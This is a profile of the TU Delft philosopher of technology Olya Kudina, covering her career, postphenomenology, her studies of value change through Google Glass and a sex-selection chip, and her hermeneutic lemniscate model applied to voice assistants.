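# Olya Kudina: career and work on technology, values and AI

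## Who is Olya Kudina, and in what tradition was she trained?

Olya Kudina is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. She studies how human values change when people take up new technologies. For example, the meaning of privacy can shift once people live with a device that films or listens. She calls such shifts value dynamism. The idea is central to her 2019 doctoral thesis and the book that grew out of it, *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023). Much of her current work concerns artificial intelligence, especially its effects on democracy.

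Kudina belongs to postphenomenology, a school in the philosophy of technology that studies how particular technologies shape the way people experience the world and act in it. Peter-Paul Verbeek, one of the school's leading figures, supervised her doctorate, and her own theory began as an extension of his.

### Career

Kudina has also worked outside academia. Her profile on the website of 4TU.Ethics and Technology, the Dutch technical universities' joint ethics centre, lists the fields as diplomacy, governmental and intergovernmental work, data protection and privacy.

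She took her doctorate at the University of Twente. She studied in the Department of Philosophy under Verbeek, according to the university's *PhD Defence Olya Kudina*, and Michael Nagenborg was her co-supervisor. The university awarded the degree on 17 May 2019 for her thesis, *The technological mediation of morality* (2019). The Dutch Research Council (NWO) supported the research through the project "Theorizing Technological Mediation: Toward an Empirical-Philosophical Theory of Technology". As its subtitle suggests, the project aimed to combine philosophical analysis with evidence about how people deal with technologies.

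While still a student, she organised a symposium at Twente in November 2016, Technology and Morality, which Verbeek chaired, and wrote an article with him on privacy and Google's camera glasses. The article, *Ethics from Within* (2019), appeared online in *Science, Technology & Human Values* in August 2018.

After the doctorate she moved from Twente to Delft, where she joined the Ethics and Philosophy of Technology section of the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management. Her first post there was postdoctoral, and in June 2020 Marin (2020), in *Behind Metamorphosis Series*, introduced her to TEDxBucharest's followers as a postdoctoral researcher from Ukraine. By 2023, when the book came out, she was an assistant professor. The European Research Council partly funded the book through Value Change, a project she worked on at Delft. She also co-directs the university's AI DeMoS Lab, which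 studies what AI can do for democratic practice.

On 26 March 2024 she became a member of The Young Academy, a group of fifty researchers within the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW). According to KNAW's *The Young Academy welcomes 10 new members* (2024), members must have earned their doctorates less than ten years before joining. They serve for five years and work on science policy, interdisciplinary research and the place of science in society.

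Sources differ on Kudina's current rank. Her social media profile listed her as an associate professor in October 2025, but the *People* page of her section at TU Delft still listed her as an assistant professor in November 2025, as did The Young Academy in June 2026. Staff pages often lag behind promotions, so the higher title may well be right.

Kudina's two-year term on The Young Academy's board began in April 2026. Max van Duijn, as chair, and the legal scholar Vasiliki Kosta also joined the board, according to The Young Academy's *New board members Max van Duijn, Vasiliki Kosta and Olya Kudina* (2026). Kudina also works on the academy's AI Challenge project, which promotes responsible use of AI among academics. On her appointment, she said she would keep pressing for diversity and inclusion in areas such as grant schemes and promotion criteria. She calls this "an aspirational goal with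 much work ahead" in myScience's *Olya Kudina appointed as board member of The Young Academy*.

### The Journal of Human-Technology Relations

Kudina and Verbeek are also the editors-in-chief of a journal, which was started partly because of her own trouble getting published. Postphenomenologists often work with designers, architects and computer scientists. During her doctorate, editors told her that her work suited neither philosophy nor social science journals, although colleagues who heard her present it saw value in it. "You wonder if what you're doing is good enough," she recalled in TU Delft OPEN Publishing's profile *Olya Kudina*.

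With her help, Verbeek had already set up a conference, Philosophy of Human-Technology Relations. Hundreds of people attended each of the first two editions, the second of which was held online because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The field had no formal organisation, so the two founded the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations* as a continuation of the conference. A starting grant from Twente supported it at first, and TU Delft OPEN Publishing, the university's open-access press, then became its publisher. Open access mattered to both founders because many universities cannot afford the fees of the large commercial publishers. The first volume opened with their editorial, *Theorizing and Criticizing Human-Technology Relations* (2023).

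The journal publishes research papers, student essays and "pictorials", which present research through drawings, visualisations or exhibitions with an accompanying narrative text. Its associate editors come from eleven disciplines. At the end of 2025, Kudina and Verbeek (2025) announced that the conference would be held in Delft.

Kudina started one of the journal's topical collections with Galit Wellner, a philosopher who has written a postphenomenological study of cell phones. It builds on *Daily life in times of war* (2024), a short essay Kudina published that December. The Journal of Human-Technology Relations' *Call for Papers in the Topical Collection* (2025) focuses on the everyday technologies that help civilians keep up their routines between air raid sirens and power cuts, whereas academic writing on technology and war mostly deals with advanced weapons, robots and military AI.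 Kudina and Wellner want studies of how people invent, adapt and repurpose these everyday technologies, and they ask contributors to stay politically non-partisan. They treat normal life in wartime as a fragile achievement that depends partly on ordinary objects.

### Postphenomenology

That way of looking at objects goes back to the American philosopher Don Ihde. He and his successors drew on phenomenology, an older tradition that describes the world as people experience it, and added ideas from American pragmatism, which ties thought closely to practice. They study concrete devices and ask how each one affects the relation between a person and the world.

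Ihde distinguished four such relations. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, sets them out with a simple notation, in which brackets show what belongs together in the person's experience:

- Embodiment, or (human – technology) → world. The technology becomes an extension of the body. People who wear glasses look through them at the world, and a blind person feels the pavement through a cane.
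- Hermeneutic relations, or human → (technology – world). The technology represents the world and the person has to read it, as a doctor reads an MRI scan. "Hermeneutic" means "having to do with interpretation".
- Alterity, or human → technology (world). The person deals with the device itself, a robot or a cash machine, while the rest of the world recedes.
- Background relations, or human (technology/world). Heating and electric light form part of the setting, and people rarely notice them.

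The same object can move from one relation to another. Air conditioning is in the background until it breaks down and somebody has to repair it. Electric light goes unnoticed in one society but would astonish people in another that had never had it. Postphenomenologists use the term "multistability" to mean that a technology has no single meaning or use apart from the people and culture around it. Kudina and Wellner hope to see multistability, among other things, in studies from war zones.

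A weakness of the scheme is that a cash machine is an odd example of "mediation" if the word means that a technology stands between a person and the world, since the customer deals with the machine and little beyond it. Danaher concedes that alterity is in some ways the antithesis of mediation, but keeps it in the scheme partly because how people understand such devices can affect how they see other things. He also complains that academics like to add the word "mediates" to otherwise banal sentences. The word is informative only when one can specify what the technology changes.

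### Verbeek and the ultrasound scan

Verbeek, who later became Rector Magnificus of the University of Amsterdam, worked on that specification. His theory of technological mediation holds that a technology in use is not a neutral tool, because it helps shape how people perceive the world and act in it. He distinguishes mediators from intermediaries, which would carry something from the world to the person and leave both unchanged. A mediator helps determine both what the person is dealing with and who the person is in that situation.

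It does so through both action and perception. Technologies affect action by opening some options and closing others. The mobile phone made it possible to reach almost anyone at any time, which raised the question of when people should. A speed bump removes the option of driving fast, and an alcohol interlock removes the option of driving drunk. Verbeek's standard example for perception is obstetric ultrasound.

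Verbeek argues that a prenatal scan does more than show expectant parents what is there. It presents the fetus as an individual, separate from the mother carrying it, and in terms of measurements that bear on its health, such as the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck. The fetus thereby becomes a possible patient. Where abortion is available, a congenital disease becomes suffering that the parents could have prevented, and expecting a child turns into choosing one, even after conception. The parents now face a decision that earlier generations did not face in this form, and they are responsible for its outcome. They can refuse the scan, but refusing is now also a choice.

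This is moral mediation, in which technology helps shape people's moral perceptions, decisions and responsibilities. The scan affects which questions come up and in what terms, though couples who see similar images can still decide differently. Verbeek's case rests on an interpretation of what the image makes visible, not on a survey of parents. It gives good reason to think that ultrasound changes the moral situation, but it doesn't show how often, or for whom, ultrasound changes the decision.

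Verbeek argues that moral agency belongs to people and technologies in combination, in response to the objection that machines cannot be moral agents. Kudina agrees. As she puts it, a technology does not define anyone's moral concerns, but its design makes some options prominent and hides others, and people act within what it offers. Most of her examples are undramatic. Glass office doors, for instance, encourage people to expect openness at work and somewhat reduce privacy, and employees begin to behave as if somebody were watching.

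Designers do not settle the matter alone either. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that artefacts have politics, citing the low bridges over Long Island's highways. Buses could not pass under them, which kept poor and Black people without cars away from the beaches, and Winner held that the planner Robert Moses intended this. Verbeek accepts that technologies carry values but gives users and regulators a larger part, because people keep finding uses that no designer planned. Facebook, for example, presumably did not build live video for mass shooters to broadcast their attacks. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to apply, because spreading agency over designers, users, regulators and devices does not settle how much blame each person involved should bear.

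### Technomoral change and the gap Kudina saw

Verbeek's theory concerns what a technology does while somebody is using it. Another Dutch philosopher, Tsjalling Swierstra, has studied technomoral change, which is change in moral beliefs, norms or practices that comes about together with new technology. For example, assisted reproduction allowed infertile, older and same-sex couples to have children, and new expectations followed about who has a right to have them.

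Such changes are easy to miss in an ordinary risk assessment. Assessors usually look at what philosophers in this field call hard impacts, such as damage to health, safety or the environment, and measure them against existing standards. Soft impacts are effects on norms and values, and may include changes to those standards. A regulator can test a smartphone for radiation, but it is much less clear how to test whether the phone will make people care less or more about privacy.

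Kudina thought the theory of mediation should be able to explain this but did not yet do so. Postphenomenologists had shown how technologies help shape people's moral intuitions and decisions, but had said much less about the values people use to judge those decisions and the technologies themselves. She proposed extending moral mediation to these values by asking how a technology can confirm what a value means to people, shift its emphasis or give it a new meaning. For ultrasound, this would mean asking both how the scan presents parents with a choice and whether living with such scans changes what people understand by a responsible parent.

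Before Kudina described morality as changing with technology, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani had argued that people and technologies "fold into" each other and keep reinventing morality as they do. Kudina finds his conclusion persuasive but his reasoning poor. Magnani treats both people and things as instruments for bringing about ethical effects, and in her view this obscures the part technologies play in how people do ethics in the first place.

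It is debatable how deep such changes go. Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions, notes that many people now regard internet access as something close to a basic right, but doubts that this is a transformation, because people always valued communication to some extent. Kudina's case does not require a transformation, because she already counts a shift of emphasis within an old value as value dynamism. This modest version of her claim is easier to defend, but it is also harder to say what would count against it.

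Besides adding a concept to postphenomenology, Kudina's proposal required the school to pay more attention to the particular people who use technologies, with their own concerns and cultural backgrounds. The school had concentrated on the technologies, but if values change because people reinterpret them, an account of that change has to include those people. The claim that technologies mediate values also does not explain how they do it. To explain that, Kudina concluded, she needed a method for studying people's moral interpretations empirically, which Verbeek's theory did not supply.

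## What did her doctoral research show about technology and values?

In her doctoral thesis, Kudina argues that technologies help shape the meaning of the values people use to judge those technologies. For example, someone who asks whether camera glasses respect privacy already has an idea of what privacy is. If the glasses alter that idea, they also alter the standard people use to judge them.

In this early work, "value dynamism" even covers cases in which people merely put into words what they had taken for granted. Evidence of it therefore doesn't have to show that people changed a view, which is much harder to show than that they voiced one. Kudina takes from the American pragmatist John Dewey the idea that values belong to practices. People rely on values to deal with difficult situations, and may revise them when they no longer help.

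The thesis became *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, a 182-page open-access book that Lexington Books published in 2023. Kudina uses "moral hermeneutics" to mean the process by which people arrive at moral intuitions and choices and revise their commitments. Technologies and culture play an active part in this process. In the book, she also responds to several objections that critics had raised against her school of thought. No published review of the book seems to have appeared.

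### Appropriation

To observe how values change, Kudina studied appropriation, the process by which people take up a technology, make sense of it and fit it into their lives and ideas. Sociologists who study how households "domesticate" new devices already used the term, for a process that begins when somebody buys a device and takes it home. In Kudina's account, appropriation can begin without a purchase, because people form ideas about a technology from news, advertising and rumour long before they can use it. She calls this projective appropriation and distinguishes it from practical appropriation, which comes with use.

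Verbeek had already suggested that appropriation might connect people's morality with how they make sense of technologies. Kudina gives the example of the stickers people put over their laptop cameras. Laptops weren't designed to have these stickers, and a sticker shows both what its owner suspects and what they want to protect. In another example, which she adapts from Swierstra, a polite host in the 1950s offered guests cigarettes. The same offer can now seem rude, although cigarettes have hardly changed.

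Appropriation never fails under Kudina's definition, because a person who refuses a technology has also made sense of it. She can therefore study products that people reject or that do not yet exist, but the concept cannot explain why some technologies become widely used. The cigarette example also shows how hard it is to isolate a technology's contribution. Manners changed largely because people learned how smoking affects health, and it is unclear how much of that change to credit to the cigarette.

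### Google Glass and the meanings of privacy

Her first test case was Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, a small screen above the right eye and a connection to Google's cloud storage. After its limited release in 2013, some businesses declared themselves "Glass-free zones", and people called inconsiderate wearers "Glassholes". Google treated privacy mainly as the wearer's control over information. It said that the lit screen and spoken commands would alert bystanders to a recording, but data protection authorities thought these signals were not enough.

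Few people owned Glass, so Kudina looked for reactions on YouTube. She chose a satirical video by the technology site Mashable about how not to be a Glasshole, which showed people using the device on a date or in the toilet. It was less than two minutes long and had more than 1.4 million views. In spring 2014 she went through all 2,064 comments by hand and discarded spam, promotion, comments that only expressed approval and anything unrelated to using Glass. That left 96, which she coded for shared concerns. She counted a concern as a theme only if it came up at least ten times, but she also kept single comments that fitted no pattern.

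Many commenters feared that Google would collect their data and share it with governments, a concern close to the usual idea of privacy as control over information. Kudina and Verbeek were more interested in the other concerns, some of which were about conversation. Someone on a date with a Glass wearer has to guess whether the wearer is listening, reading a message or filming. Here privacy depends on attention as well as on data. Google had designed the screen for brief glances that would not distract wearers from what was happening around them, but in practice using the device took a lot of concentration.

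Other commenters wanted to limit other people's access to them. One did not want a Glass wearer walking into the sauna at the gym, and recalled how irritating it had been in 1990 when somebody made a call on a brick-sized Motorola in a grocery queue. A few threatened violence. Others worried about experiences and memories, and asked why people could not go dirt biking without showing it to the whole internet. Kudina interprets this as a wish to form good memories, and connects it with being able to forget, which permanent online records make harder.

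Finally, commenters discussed privacy in public. One complained that anybody could now film anybody in the street, and another replied sarcastically that surely nobody expects privacy there. Kudina thinks people do expect some. Strangers normally look past one another, and this "civil inattention" lets them be in public without feeling watched. A Glass wearer can film somebody just by facing them, whereas a person filming with a phone usually has to hold it up.

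The comments are good evidence that privacy means more to people than control over data, but weaker evidence that Glass changed its meaning. Nobody uses the word "privacy" in the comments Kudina prints on conversation, access to the self and memories, and she says she inferred it from the context. Scholars had already described civil inattention and several other kinds of privacy before Kudina and Verbeek published their study, and there is no record of what these commenters thought before they heard of Glass. Kudina writes that the device led people to expose understandings they already had. This is value dynamism in her broad sense, but it does not require privacy to have gained a new meaning.

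*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, an article she later wrote with the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel, goes further and describes people around Glass wearers devising "multiple new understandings of privacy". But the commenters were viewers of a satirical video, and many may never have met a wearer. At least one wore Glass and described choosing carefully when and where to put it on.

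### The Collingridge dilemma

Kudina and Verbeek wanted the Glass study to help with a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in its development, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in society that changing it is difficult.

*Ethics from Within* adds an ethical version of this dilemma. Developers design a technology with certain values in mind, but by the time its social effects appear, it may have altered the values people use to judge them. The contraceptive pill, for example, loosened the connection between sex and reproduction, which allowed people to see homosexuality differently. Anyone who assessed the pill beforehand by the sexual norms of the time would have been using norms that the pill was about to affect.

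Other scholars have used this version. *An absurdist ethics of AI* quotes it to argue that general principles for AI are not enough on their own. People still have to decide what the principles mean in particular cases, and the technology affects those decisions.

Two main responses to the dilemma already existed. Swierstra and his colleagues write technomoral scenarios, which are researched stories about how a technology and the morality around it might develop together. The stories are meant to provoke debate and are often set in a distant future. Van de Poel doubts that anyone can predict such developments and worries that scenarios distract the public from real problems. He proposes treating each new technology as a social experiment, subject to sixteen ethical conditions derived from four principles of bioethics.

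Kudina and Verbeek find the scenarios too speculative to be reliable. But they think van de Poel gives up too much, since responsible experimenters need some idea of the values people will use to judge the result. They propose instead to study how people reinterpret values as a technology arrives, and to base modest expectations on that. In the book, Kudina calls this timing "just in time".

Kudina treats YouTube commenters' predictions as evidence of what people care about now and of where the emphasis is already shifting, not as forecasts. This is her reply to the possible objection that her approach merely leaves the speculation to the commenters. She accepts that some of the changes she anticipates will never happen and that other changes will come as a surprise.

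This answer is reasonable, but it only reduces the dilemma. A designer could learn from the 2014 comments that bystanders want to know when somebody is filming them, and that concern lasted. *Exploring social perceptions of everyday smartglass use in Australia* notes that Meta's Ray-Ban Stories, glasses with a camera but no display, drew the attention of Australia's privacy regulator when they went on sale there in September 2021. But nobody could learn from the comments how people would feel after ten years among such glasses.

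The timing was also worse in practice, because Google withdrew Glass for a redesign in 2015 and the article appeared online more than three years later. Kudina acknowledges that she has not shown how the method would resolve the dilemma, and leaves this to a further study.

Kudina suggests that designers might use studies of how people appropriate a technology, including designers who follow Value Sensitive Design. This method, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed, asks designers to consider values from the start and lists twelve. Designers who follow it often define privacy only as control over information and secure it through informed consent. With Google Glass, the wearer's consent does not protect the privacy of the person across the table. A study of appropriation could show designers what their definition omits, but they would need extra time and training, and would still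 have to make trade-offs.

### From comments to interviews

Another drawback of using YouTube comments was that Kudina could not ask the commenters why they had made a remark or how it related to the rest of their lives. She needed a more thorough method, and critics of postphenomenology said it needed one too.

Aagaard and colleagues, who edited a 2018 volume on the school, had reported that others considered it "not empirical enough". They noted that its members often drew on science magazines or their own life stories. Ihde, for instance, had written about his own experience with acoustic and heart implant technologies. The ethnographer Annemarie Mol had similarly objected to treating one person's account of themselves as something much grander.

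Kudina's supervisor, Verbeek, had recommended conversation analysis, in which researchers record everyday talk and examine its turns, pauses and tone to see how speakers assign blame or claim authority. Kudina disagreed because she cared more about what people said than about how they took turns, and because everyday conversations about an unreleased product are rare.

She instead chose Interpretative Phenomenological Analysis (IPA), a method that Jonathan Smith and other psychologists had developed since the 1990s. Researchers most often use it to study the experience of illness. An IPA researcher interviews a few people, often ten or fewer, with open questions and transcribes their answers word for word. The researcher then rereads each transcript, makes notes, develops themes and looks for connections among them. The researcher looks for patterns across the group only after doing this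 for each person.

Researchers who use IPA speak of a "double hermeneutic", in which participants interpret their experiences and the researcher interprets those interpretations. The analysis remains subjective, but researchers are expected to quote enough of the interviews for readers to check it.

This answers part of the criticism, because the evidence comes from people other than the philosopher and others can inspect the steps. But IPA is a method for studying lived experience, and Kudina applied it to a device that nobody had used. She replies that Smith and his co-authors also allow it to be used to study perceptions and views. The participants could draw on their experience of being somebody's child, and on their thoughts about having children and living in the Netherlands.

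### The sex-selection chip

The device was a Dutch chip for analysing sperm. Its developers were working on fertility problems, but in principle a similar chip could separate sperm carrying an X chromosome from the slightly lighter sperm carrying a Y. Parents could then choose a child's sex before conception.

According to the figures Kudina cites, existing methods of sex selection were expensive. Sorting sperm in a clinic cost 1,300 to 3,400 dollars per attempt and worked 75 to 85 percent of the time. Testing embryos was about 99 percent reliable but required in vitro fertilisation and cost 18,000 to 25,000 dollars. One journalist imagined drugstores selling the chip for 12.95 dollars. Its developers did not support this use, and most countries forbid sex selection without a medical reason, so Kudina was asking about a product that might never exist.

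She began with the ethical literature and concluded from it that a cheap home kit could make sex selection seem ordinary, give men a larger role in it, and turn patients into customers who feel entitled to a choice.

She then interviewed four men and three women, aged 26 to 56, who had been born in the Netherlands and lived there. They included students, social workers, office staff and people without a job. People in the Randstad, the country's urban centre, seem less hesitant about new technology, so Kudina took care to recruit outside it. But all seven participants came from Limburg, Noord-Brabant, Gelderland and Overijssel, which are all outside the Randstad, so the group may have been more hesitant than the Dutch population as a whole.

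Kudina identified five themes. A theme normally had to appear in at least four interviews, but she could also include a theme that dominated only one or two interviews.

- Good parenthood came up in all seven interviews. Participants thought that parents should accept the child they get, and feared that parents who had chosen a sex would expect the child to behave accordingly.
- Six people discussed sex, gender and culture. Many of them found sex and gender hard to separate, and worried that the chip would strengthen stereotypes and make life harder for people who fit neither category.
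- Perfectionism was a further concern. Participants saw the chip as part of a social pressure to plan the ideal family. "It's like you have to sketch your entire life," said a woman whom Kudina calls Melanie.
- Participants also valued naturalness, though they knew that technology already affects what counts as natural, from the colour of tomatoes to in vitro fertilisation.
- Liberalism and free choice came up explicitly in at least four interviews.

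### Free choice and its limits

Kudina presents only the last theme in detail, quoting four people at length. Most participants described Dutch society as liberal and were proud of it. Three compared the chip with assisted dying, which the Dutch were then debating for people who are tired of life but not ill.

Matthias thought that a country so permissive about death might well accept sex selection too, but he was uneasy because people who ask to die decide about their own lives, whereas parents who choose a child's sex decide for someone who does not exist yet. Hendriks made the same distinction. He strongly supported the right to abortion and to end one's own life, but said that liberalism does not mean freedom in every respect. He thought society had more right to an opinion on sex selection because it affects another person.

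Paul made the same comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. He would not use the chip himself, but he thought that if old people may end their lives because it matters to them, parents should have this choice too. Lucy found it hard to deny people the chip, but decided that good parents should have as little choice as possible about the child they get.

Three of these four people found a limit to free choice, though Matthias did so tentatively. Their main argument has a gap. The chip takes no decision away from the child, because no child chooses its own sex anyway. It lets parents decide what was previously left to chance. Lucy's objection addresses this more directly, because it concerns how choosing affects parents.

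Kudina concludes that the participants redefined the scope of liberalism in response to the chip. Another interpretation is that they applied a familiar principle, that freedom extends to one's own affairs, to an unfamiliar case. Redefining a value and applying it to a new case may feel much the same to participants, and a single interview cannot show which happened.

The interviews also cannot show that the chip caused any of this. Kudina did not interview a comparison group about older methods of sex selection, and worries about parenthood and gender were already common in the debate over those methods. Her questions also contributed to the answers. After Hendriks brought up liberalism, she asked him directly how it related to the technology, and he may not have connected the two so explicitly otherwise.

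Kudina acknowledges that her seven participants cannot represent a population. In a Dutch survey from 1996, 78 percent of respondents condemned an earlier form of sex selection. Her interviews cannot update that figure, but they can suggest why people might respond this way, including different reasons for the same answer. She considers the small scale a strength for this purpose and lists the labour involved as the main drawback. IPA prefers participants with a shared experience or background, but hers had little in common beyond being Dutch.

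The closest example of a change over time is the story of Hendriks's parents, devout Christian farmers who at first refused to select the sex of their calves because they believed it would interfere with God's plan. Then his father got a third male calf in a row, which was bad luck on a farm that depends on cows. The family tried the technology for one animal, then for two, and slowly got used to it. Kudina considers this an exceptionally clear example of moral hermeneutics. However, the story is second-hand, and the father may have put income ahead of a belief he still held.

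Melanie expected something similar to happen to her. She said that in twenty years choosing a boy or a girl might be completely normal, and she might wonder whether she had ever objected. Interviewing the same seven people again after that long would be a much better test of whether their values had changed.

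## How did she develop her account of value change at Delft?

In her thesis, Kudina had studied how individuals reinterpret a value when they face a new device. At Delft, she took up the larger question of how the values of a whole society change, which was the subject of the Value Change project that van de Poel led from 2018 to 2023.

The European Research Council supported the project with a 2.5 million euro Advanced Grant. According to TU Delft's *2.5 million euro ERC grant for Ibo van de Poel*, the team wanted a philosophical theory that would help sociotechnical systems adapt to changing values. These systems combine technical parts with the people, institutions and rules around them. TU Delft's examples were gas infrastructure, energy grids, blockchains and self-driving cars. A gas network can outlast the priorities of the people who planned it, but methods such as Value Sensitive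 Design assumed that values stay the same, which TU Delft called a "blind spot". In *How to deal with value change as a designer/engineer?* (2023), Delft Design for Values announced that the project had also produced a white paper for engineers and designers on the types of value change and how to deal with them.

### Values as tools for judging situations

Van de Poel and Kudina published their theory in 2022 in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*. Van de Poel wrote most of the article, and Kudina wrote most of the section that applies the theory to technologies.

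Following Dewey, Kudina and her co-author treat values as tools, or "evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences" and that people in a society share to some extent. Philosophers, by contrast, have often treated morality as eternal. On the pair's account, values help people notice what is morally at stake, judge it and think of ways to respond. For example, concern for privacy might suggest, but would not require, designing a COVID-19 tracing app that stores data on people's own phones rather than in a central database.

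Dewey used the word "value" in three senses. An immediate value is a gut reaction, such as discomfort at a dinner companion's camera glasses. A generalised value is an abstract idea, such as privacy, that people have built up from earlier cases. The remaining sense is the value that people bring about when they judge a particular case and act on their judgement. The article reserves the plain word for generalised values and explains change through the way all three interact:

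1. A technology creates what Dewey called an indeterminate situation. Something feels wrong, but nobody can yet say what the problem is.
2. People's immediate reaction clashes with a generalised value.
3. The clash starts an inquiry. People try out existing values as hypotheses about what the problem is, and reinterpret them as they go.
4. They act on a solution. If it fails or creates a new problem, the inquiry starts again.

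On this account, technology affects values indirectly, by creating situations that may lead people to change them. An inquiry begins only if somebody feels uneasy.

### Three kinds of value change

The authors illustrate the possible outcomes with the example of Jane, a hungry woman having lunch with her brother Bob. They have four slices of bread. Jane wants them all, but she also believes in sharing. After some thought, she decides that she may take three, because she is hungrier than Bob and would be satisfied with one slice if she were him.

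Jane's new interpretation of justice is value dynamism if it applies only to this lunch. The article's technological example is Google Glass, which led people to understand privacy as more than control over information. This was value dynamism as long as these new understandings of privacy applied only to Glass. The term is narrower in the article than in Kudina's thesis, where it also covered lasting changes.

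Value adaptation occurs when a reinterpretation carries over to other situations. If Jane and many others keep finding that fair shares depend on need, society's general idea of justice might shift away from equal shares, or the two ideas might exist side by side. The authors give the right to be forgotten as an example. They describe the early internet as based on the value of remembering everything, which began to cause trouble as old information about people resurfaced. A teacher lost a job over an old Facebook photo with bottles of alcohol in it, and people who had served their sentences long ago could not find work because their convictions came first in search results. After many such cases, Europe introduced a right in 2014 to have some material removed.

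In value emergence, existing values do not help and people develop a new one. In the paper's hypothetical example, a society has no idea of justice, and whoever has food eats all of it. The others get angry, and because anyone can run short of food, people discover that sharing works better. The habit spreads and eventually becomes a value. The paper's real-world example is sustainability. Pesticides, nuclear disasters and other damage weakened the belief in steady progress, television spread images of the damage, and sustainability became a worldwide concern after the United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987.

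These kinds can overlap. The authors concede that the right to be forgotten could count as any of the three, since a British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind. Sustainability is not entirely new either. The term dates from German forestry in 1713, and Plato worried about the dangers of farming and mining. Whether a value counts as new depends partly on how broadly one defines it. Values can also gain or lose importance without changing their meaning, as health and safety did during the pandemic.

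The article presents the three kinds as ideal types, so such mixed cases don't refute the theory. A more serious limitation for designers is that the theory describes changes better than it predicts them. A generalised value changes only after many people reach similar conclusions, and the article gives no way to predict which local reinterpretations will spread.

### Moral uncertainty and the contraceptive pill

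In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel try to explain why some moral changes cause years of argument while others happen almost unnoticed. Philip Nickel, the first author, is a philosopher at Eindhoven University of Technology.

Swierstra had argued that technology starts a debate by upsetting moral routines, which people normally follow without thinking. Nickel and his co-authors find this explanation incomplete. They imagine a world in which the contraceptive pill arrives and people simply adjust, as they might after moving from the country to the city, so the routine changes without any upheaval. Conversely, the mere prospect of something like the sex-selection chip can disturb people before it has changed any routine.

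They explain value change through moral uncertainty, in which people do not know which values apply to a situation or how to apply them. People try to resolve this uncertainty through moral inquiry, usually together, by finding new values and concepts. The uncertainty is distressing, and it is risky because someone may propose a new way of thinking about sex or parenthood that nobody else accepts.

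The United States approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Adolescents had to ask themselves what they thought of casual sex. Students and staff at a public university in California were unsure whether the campus health service should provide contraception. Some doctors embraced the pill, but others argued that it was not a medical treatment because people used it for social reasons. It was also unclear whether family planning clinics or ordinary doctors should have authority over it. Many Catholics softened their views in the 1960s, while church leaders remained opposed. Black women had reason to distrust birth control programmes after slavery and coercion in clinics, but they also had to contend with black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have children.

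Nickel and colleagues call this "differential disruption". The same technology raises different questions for different people, depending on their position and on who controls access to it. This account improves on describing the sexual revolution as a switch from one set of values to another. It also suggests that someone assessing a new technology should ask who will be uncertain, and about what.

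The pill's own effect is less clear. In *Understanding value change*, Van de Poel (2022) notes that personal values in the Netherlands had already begun to shift when the pill arrived there around 1963, and that condoms had allowed casual sex for centuries. He thinks it mattered that women could take the pill for other reasons and at times other than when they had sex, which made the pill less of a taboo. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives because these could lead to abortions, and the pill removed that objection. By 1976, 40 percent of Dutch women used it, and he doubts that all of them wanted looser sexual morals.

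The moral uncertainty paper has two further weaknesses. First, it lacks a comparable case of quiet change, so it cannot show that uncertainty makes the difference. Its other cases are the home pregnancy test and brain death, and people have described all three as revolutions. The authors mention software for cheating in car emissions tests, which caused indignation but little uncertainty, but they do not examine it in detail. Second, two of the paper's claims contradict each other as they stand. The authors write that whenever moral routines are disrupted "there is always a moment of moral uncertainty", and then suggest that social media may disrupt morality by bypassing uncertainty, because hostile groups no longer inquire into anything together.

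### The hermeneutic lemniscate

Kudina's work with van de Poel and Nickel explains why people start to rethink their values, but it explains less about what a device contributes during use. Kudina has her own model of that contribution, the hermeneutic lemniscate, which she first published in 2021 and then developed in her book. A lemniscate is a figure eight on its side (∞). One loop joins the person to the technology, and the other the technology to the sociocultural world.

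The model combines two older ones. In the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's version of the hermeneutic circle, people always approach something new with expectations, which he called prejudices in the old, neutral sense of "pre-judgements". The encounter corrects these expectations, which then become the background for the next encounter. Moral beliefs are part of that background, so trying to understand a new device can also unsettle a person's values.

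Kudina objects that Gadamer's circle runs directly between the person and the world and leaves out technology. When somebody plays a song at home, the circle includes the listener's expectations and the artist's style. If they use a smart speaker, the experience also includes having to phrase the request correctly, speak clearly, keep the room fairly quiet and have a working internet connection.

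Ihde's hermeneutic relation, human → (technology – world), includes the technology, but Kudina objects that the arrow runs only one way. The scheme does not explain how the world that a device presents changes the person and what they bring to the next encounter. Verbeek had added that people and technologies shape each other, but in her view he did not explain how.

Kudina's better argument against Ihde's diagram is that people learn from what a device shows them, which a one-way arrow leaves out. She also points out that some users cannot make themselves understood by voice assistants because of their accent or because a stroke or oral cancer has impaired their speech, but this is a fault in the products and does not show that the diagram is wrong.

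A request for the local news shows how the figure eight works. The person wakes the assistant, picks a station and gives a command. The software combines this with its settings, databases and the user's location. The news item conveys something about the wider world and reflects the values of whoever produced it. The listener hears it in a particular voice, often female by default, and in a chatty or formal style. The listener may now understand both the world and the device differently, and brings that understanding to the next request.

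Any such understanding is temporary. What a technology means to a family can change even when the technology stays the same. For example, parents who had put a speaker in a child's bedroom to tell bedtime stories might remove it after hearing about privacy problems in the news.

The technology is in the middle of the figure eight, but Kudina says that nothing is the centre, because the technology, the person and the culture all contribute. A researcher could equally start from culture and ask, for instance, why households in Asia might adopt voice assistants faster than those in Europe. However, the three need not contribute equally, and the figure eight cannot represent differences in power, such as the manufacturer's power to choose the default voice and decide which alternatives to offer.

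Kudina and Coeckelbergh (2021) pay more attention to power. Drawing on interviews with users of voice assistants, they argue that people can change the meanings a device suggests and thereby intervene in the power relations around it.

### What voice assistants do to values

Kudina uses voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri to show how the process affects moral perceptions, actions and values. On perceptions, she cites a 2019 UNESCO report which warned that female-voiced assistants spread gender bias and tolerance of verbal abuse. When a journalist called Siri "hot", for example, it answered playfully instead of objecting.

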